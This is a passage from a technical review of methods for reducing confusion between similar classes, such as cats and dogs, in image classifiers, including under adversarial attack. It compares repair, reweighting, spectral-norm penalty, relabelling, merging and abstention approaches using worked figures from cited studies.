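Output smoothing shows why the sum for the pair isn't enough. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.35 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.20 for deer. Multiplying the first two by 0.4 gives 0.14 and 0.18, so the label changes from "dog" to "deer". The network makes one fewer mistake between cats and dogs, but the answer is still wrong. If the picture had shown a dog, the change would have turned a correct answer into an error.

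If both classes have the same multiplier, this repair can't change which of them has the higher score. It can only move pictures to a third class. A developer may want this if one particular confusion is unacceptable. Zhong and colleagues cite Google's photo app, which tagged a picture of two Black people as "gorillas", and suggest that its developers might accept some less offensive mistakes to prevent that one.

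The other four repairs can move the boundary between the two classes or change the features that define it, so they could in principle produce a result like network C. Zhong and colleagues warn that shifting the boundary may also spoil the boundaries with other classes.

Tests of the five repairs covered both confusion and bias in six settings, with four datasets and five network designs. In every setting, at least one repair greatly reduced the error with little loss of overall performance. The best repair varied, so a developer who tries all five should choose between them on one set of pictures and measure the result on another. Using the same pictures for both would overstate how well the chosen repair works.

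By their default standard, a repair succeeds if it reduces the confusion by more than 25% and lowers overall accuracy by less than 1% of its original value. For the network with an 8.1% confusion between cats and dogs, a 25% reduction would leave 6.1%, still more than twice the rate of the next most confused pair. But their measure averages both directions, so a change that made the network mistake fewer cats for dogs but correspondingly more dogs for cats would not count as a repair.

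These repairs are for errors on ordinary pictures. Zhong and colleagues treat norm-bounded attacks as a separate problem, with adversarial training as one remedy.

In *Improving Adversarial Training from the Perspective of Class-Flipping Distribution*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) use pairs of confused classes to guide adversarial training. They count which wrong labels attacked pictures of each class receive, and find that every class has one especially misleading label. Their method aims the training attacks on each class at that label, and scales the class's perturbation limit by the share of its pictures that receive that label.

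If "dog" is the most misleading label for cats and "cat" is the most misleading label for dogs, training pushes against the same boundary from both sides. Moving the boundary towards one class would make attacks on that class more successful, so this design has a better chance of separating the pair than a weight on cats alone. The advantage disappears if the confusion goes only one way, for example if frogs are mostly mistaken for cats but cats are mostly mistaken for dogs.

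Zhou and colleagues report that the method works on datasets with different numbers of classes. By contrast, *FERD*, which learns from generated pictures, spreads its attacks evenly over all wrong classes. Comparing the two on the same network, with errors counted in both directions, would show which is better for a confused pair.

### Penalising the confusion matrix

Benz and colleagues also tried using the values in the confusion matrix as a penalty during training, but dropped it because it either lowered overall accuracy a lot or barely made the classes more equal. Jin and colleagues had more success penalizing the spectral norm of the confusion matrix measured under attack, with its diagonal, which holds the correct answers, set to zero.

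The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. Jin and colleagues use it because it limits the error of the worst class. They prove that

worst-class robust error ≤ ν · (spectral norm on the attacked training pictures) + a further term

where ν depends on the number of classes, and the further term depends on the network's weights and the number of training pictures per class. For ten classes, ν is at most √10, or about 3.2. In a million randomly generated matrices, the value needed never exceeded 1.16. The proof covers simple feedforward networks and ℓ2 perturbations, while most of their experiments used residual networks and the ℓ∞ norm, so it motivates the penalty but doesn't guarantee those results.

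A count of errors has no useful gradient, because it stays constant until a predicted label changes. The method therefore replaces each count with a measure of how far the network's probabilities are from the correct label on the misclassified pictures. It multiplies each measure by the matrix entry's effect on the spectral norm, and adds the sum to the adversarial training loss.

Suppose a network labels 30% of cats as dogs and 10% of dogs as cats, and makes no other errors. The spectral norm that the penalty is meant to reduce is then 0.30, the larger of the two rates.

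| Change in the errors | Spectral norm | Sum of the two rates for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 20% in each direction | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 25% in each direction | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cat errors spread evenly over dog, frog and deer | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 20% of cats labelled dog, 5% of dogs labelled cat | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Only the last row has fewer errors in total. The penalty also falls when errors become more equal or spread to other classes, even if the network confuses cats and dogs more often, as in the third row. A lower spectral norm therefore doesn't show that the network separates them better.

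Jin and colleagues compare the confusion matrix of a network trained with TRADES with that of a network trained with their method, and describe the second as more uniform. We would expect a more uniform matrix if their method spreads errors out, but also if it actually separates the most confused pairs.

Two epochs of further training with the penalty raised a TRADES-trained network's average accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.5% to 53.5%, and its worst-class accuracy from 23.2% to 36.3%. The class that had been worst gained at least 131 correct pictures, but the total for all classes rose by only 95, so the other nine classes lost at least 36 between them. Most of the gain seems to be real, but part of it may have come from classifying fewer dogs correctly.

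The advantage over FAAL, the best earlier method, was much smaller. FAAL trains for the least favourable mix of classes, and it reached 52.5% on average and 35.4% on the worst class, also after two more epochs of training. Two more epochs of TRADES without the penalty might also have changed the result, so that would be a useful control.

### Optimising the mix of classes

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* proposes a method called CODAT that also trains for an unfavourable mix of classes, but calculates the mix with a formula. Let R(k) be the average loss on attacked pictures of class k, R̄ the mean of these losses over all classes, and V their variance. The weight of each class is then

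w(k) = 1 + √(η/V) · (R(k) − R̄)

where η limits how far the mix may depart from equal shares. Training with these weights is equivalent to minimising R̄ + √(ηV), so the method penalises differences between classes as well as the average loss.

Suppose the losses are 2.0 for cat, 1.6 for dog and 0.6 for truck. The mean is 1.4 and the variance about 0.35. With η = 0.3, CODAT's weights are 1.56 for cat, 1.19 for dog and 0.26 for truck. CODAT takes weight from trucks, even though trucks have little to do with why cats are hard, because it doesn't use any information about which classes a network confuses. DAFA takes most of the extra weight for cats from dogs.

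The formula can also give a class a negative weight, and training would then increase that class's loss. At η = 0.8, the best value for the larger network, this happens to any class whose loss is more than 1.12 standard deviations below the mean. Automobile is the class most likely to be affected, and it is also the only exception the paper notes to CODAT's advantage over the other fairness methods.

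On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet, CODAT had an average accuracy of 46.6% under AutoAttack and a worst-class accuracy of 32.3%, compared with 47.0% and 18.8% for ordinary adversarial training. CODAT classified at least 135 more images correctly in the worst class but at least 179 fewer in the other nine combined, so here it mainly moved errors between classes. Average clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 80.6%, or 319 more errors, while worst-class clean accuracy rose by only one point.

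The gains were smaller on three other datasets. Worst-class accuracy rose from 31.9% to 38.6% on SVHN (a dataset of house numbers), from 5.8% to 13.3% on STL-10, and from 1% to 2% on CIFAR-100.

These tables report accuracy by class, not how often the network confuses cats with dogs. CODAT's largest gains over ordinary adversarial training and TRADES were for cat and deer, but the network could have achieved them by choosing those labels more often, which could also mislabel more dogs as cats and more birds as deer. Publishing the confusion matrix entries for the most confused pairs would show whether this happened.

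### Changing the pictures, the labels or the task

Reweighting can't add information that the pictures lack. If cats and dogs overlap in every feature the network can use, reweighting only changes which class gets the errors. New examples can help if they show a difference the network has not learned, or break a misleading association. DeepInspect's retraining on COCO gives some evidence of this, but only for baseball bats and gloves.

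More pictures of the same kind seem less useful for closing the gap between the worst class and the average. Before Jin and colleagues trained their TRADES network further, its average error under AutoAttack was 47.5% and its worst-class error was 76.8%, 1.6 times as high. The network trained with a million generated pictures had errors of 39.0% and 66.2%, a ratio of 1.7. The generated pictures may have helped every class, but the worst class was no closer to the average in relative terms. This comparison is rough because the networks differ in size and training method.

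If the error depends on the background, the new pictures should show both classes against the same range of backgrounds. Changing the background only for cats, as in the white-background test, could teach the network to associate white backgrounds with cats.

Correcting labels is worthwhile if the relabelled sample contains many mistakes. In CIFAR-10's test set, faulty labels are too rare to explain most errors, but other datasets have far more. The developer should correct the test labels as well as the training labels, because otherwise a network that has learned the correct answer will appear to get worse. If informed people still disagree about an image, soft labels suit it better than a single label, though the experiments described earlier did not test whether soft labels help with particular pairs of classes in a robust network.

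Merging cat and dog into one class removes the confusion by definition. The counts that Tian, Kuang and colleagues published for one robust network show how much this would help:

| 1,000 test cats | Labelled cat | Labelled cat or dog |
|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 710 | 798 |
| Under attack | 262 | 516 |

Even with the classes merged, almost half of the attacked cats would have the wrong label. The true share would probably be higher, because an attacker who knew about the merger would no longer try to turn cats into dogs.

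Merging the classes after training may be better than merging them before, because training on detailed classes made Sanyal and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network more robust. Merging is an option only if the user doesn't need to know which animal is in the picture.

A network can also be set to abstain, for example when its two highest probabilities are close. Tian, Kuang and colleagues offer indirect evidence that this would catch many of the pictures the network would otherwise mislabel. In the robust networks they tested, the probabilities were most even for deer, followed by cats. But for the same reason, the network would also abstain on many cats that it would have labelled correctly.

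The developer therefore has to report how many pictures the network rejects along with the errors on the rest, because a network could avoid confusing cats and dogs by rejecting every picture of them. Confidence is a weak safeguard under attack, because an attacker can try to make the wrong answer look certain. A stricter rule would accept only pictures with a certificate that no perturbation within ε can change the network's label. This would prevent the attacks the certificate covers, but not mistakes on unaltered pictures.

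### Matching the remedy to the failure

Adversarial training is still the natural starting point against norm-bounded attackers. Xu and colleagues' standard network failed on every attacked image, so no adjustment between classes could have made it safe. But neither high average robust accuracy nor improved accuracy on the worst class shows that confused pairs are safe. A developer who adds a class-level method should compare it with plain adversarial training on the same network, counting the errors in both directions between the confused classes and the total errors.

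| Failure | Evidence needed | Suitable remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network confuses two classes on ordinary pictures | Clean confusion matrix from several training runs, with errors in both directions | Pictures that show the difference between the classes, or retraining aimed at the pair | Real resemblance between the classes, and attacks |
| One direction of the confusion does much more harm | Clean confusion matrix and an estimate of the cost of each error | A class weight or a shifted decision threshold | The total number of errors, which may rise |
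| Small perturbations change many labels | Average and worst-class accuracy under a strong attack | Adversarial or certified training | Class confusions, and some loss of clean accuracy |
| Attacks succeed mainly between two classes | Attacked confusion matrix and targeted attacks in both directions | Adversarial training with attacks, limits or penalties aimed at the pair | Overlap between the classes, and errors moved to other classes |
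| The network relies on misleading backgrounds | Tests with the backgrounds of both classes changed in the same way | Training pictures of both classes on varied backgrounds | Confusions caused by the animals themselves |
| Labels are wrong or incomplete | A relabelled sample that includes pictures the network got right | Corrected labels, or several labels per picture | Errors on correctly labelled pictures, and most attacks |
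| The picture doesn't show which class is correct | Disagreement between informed people | Abstaining, soft labels or sharper pictures | Refused pictures, and confident mistakes |
| The distinction between the classes doesn't matter to the user | The user's requirements and the errors left after merging | Merging the classes after training | Errors and attacks that lead to any other class |
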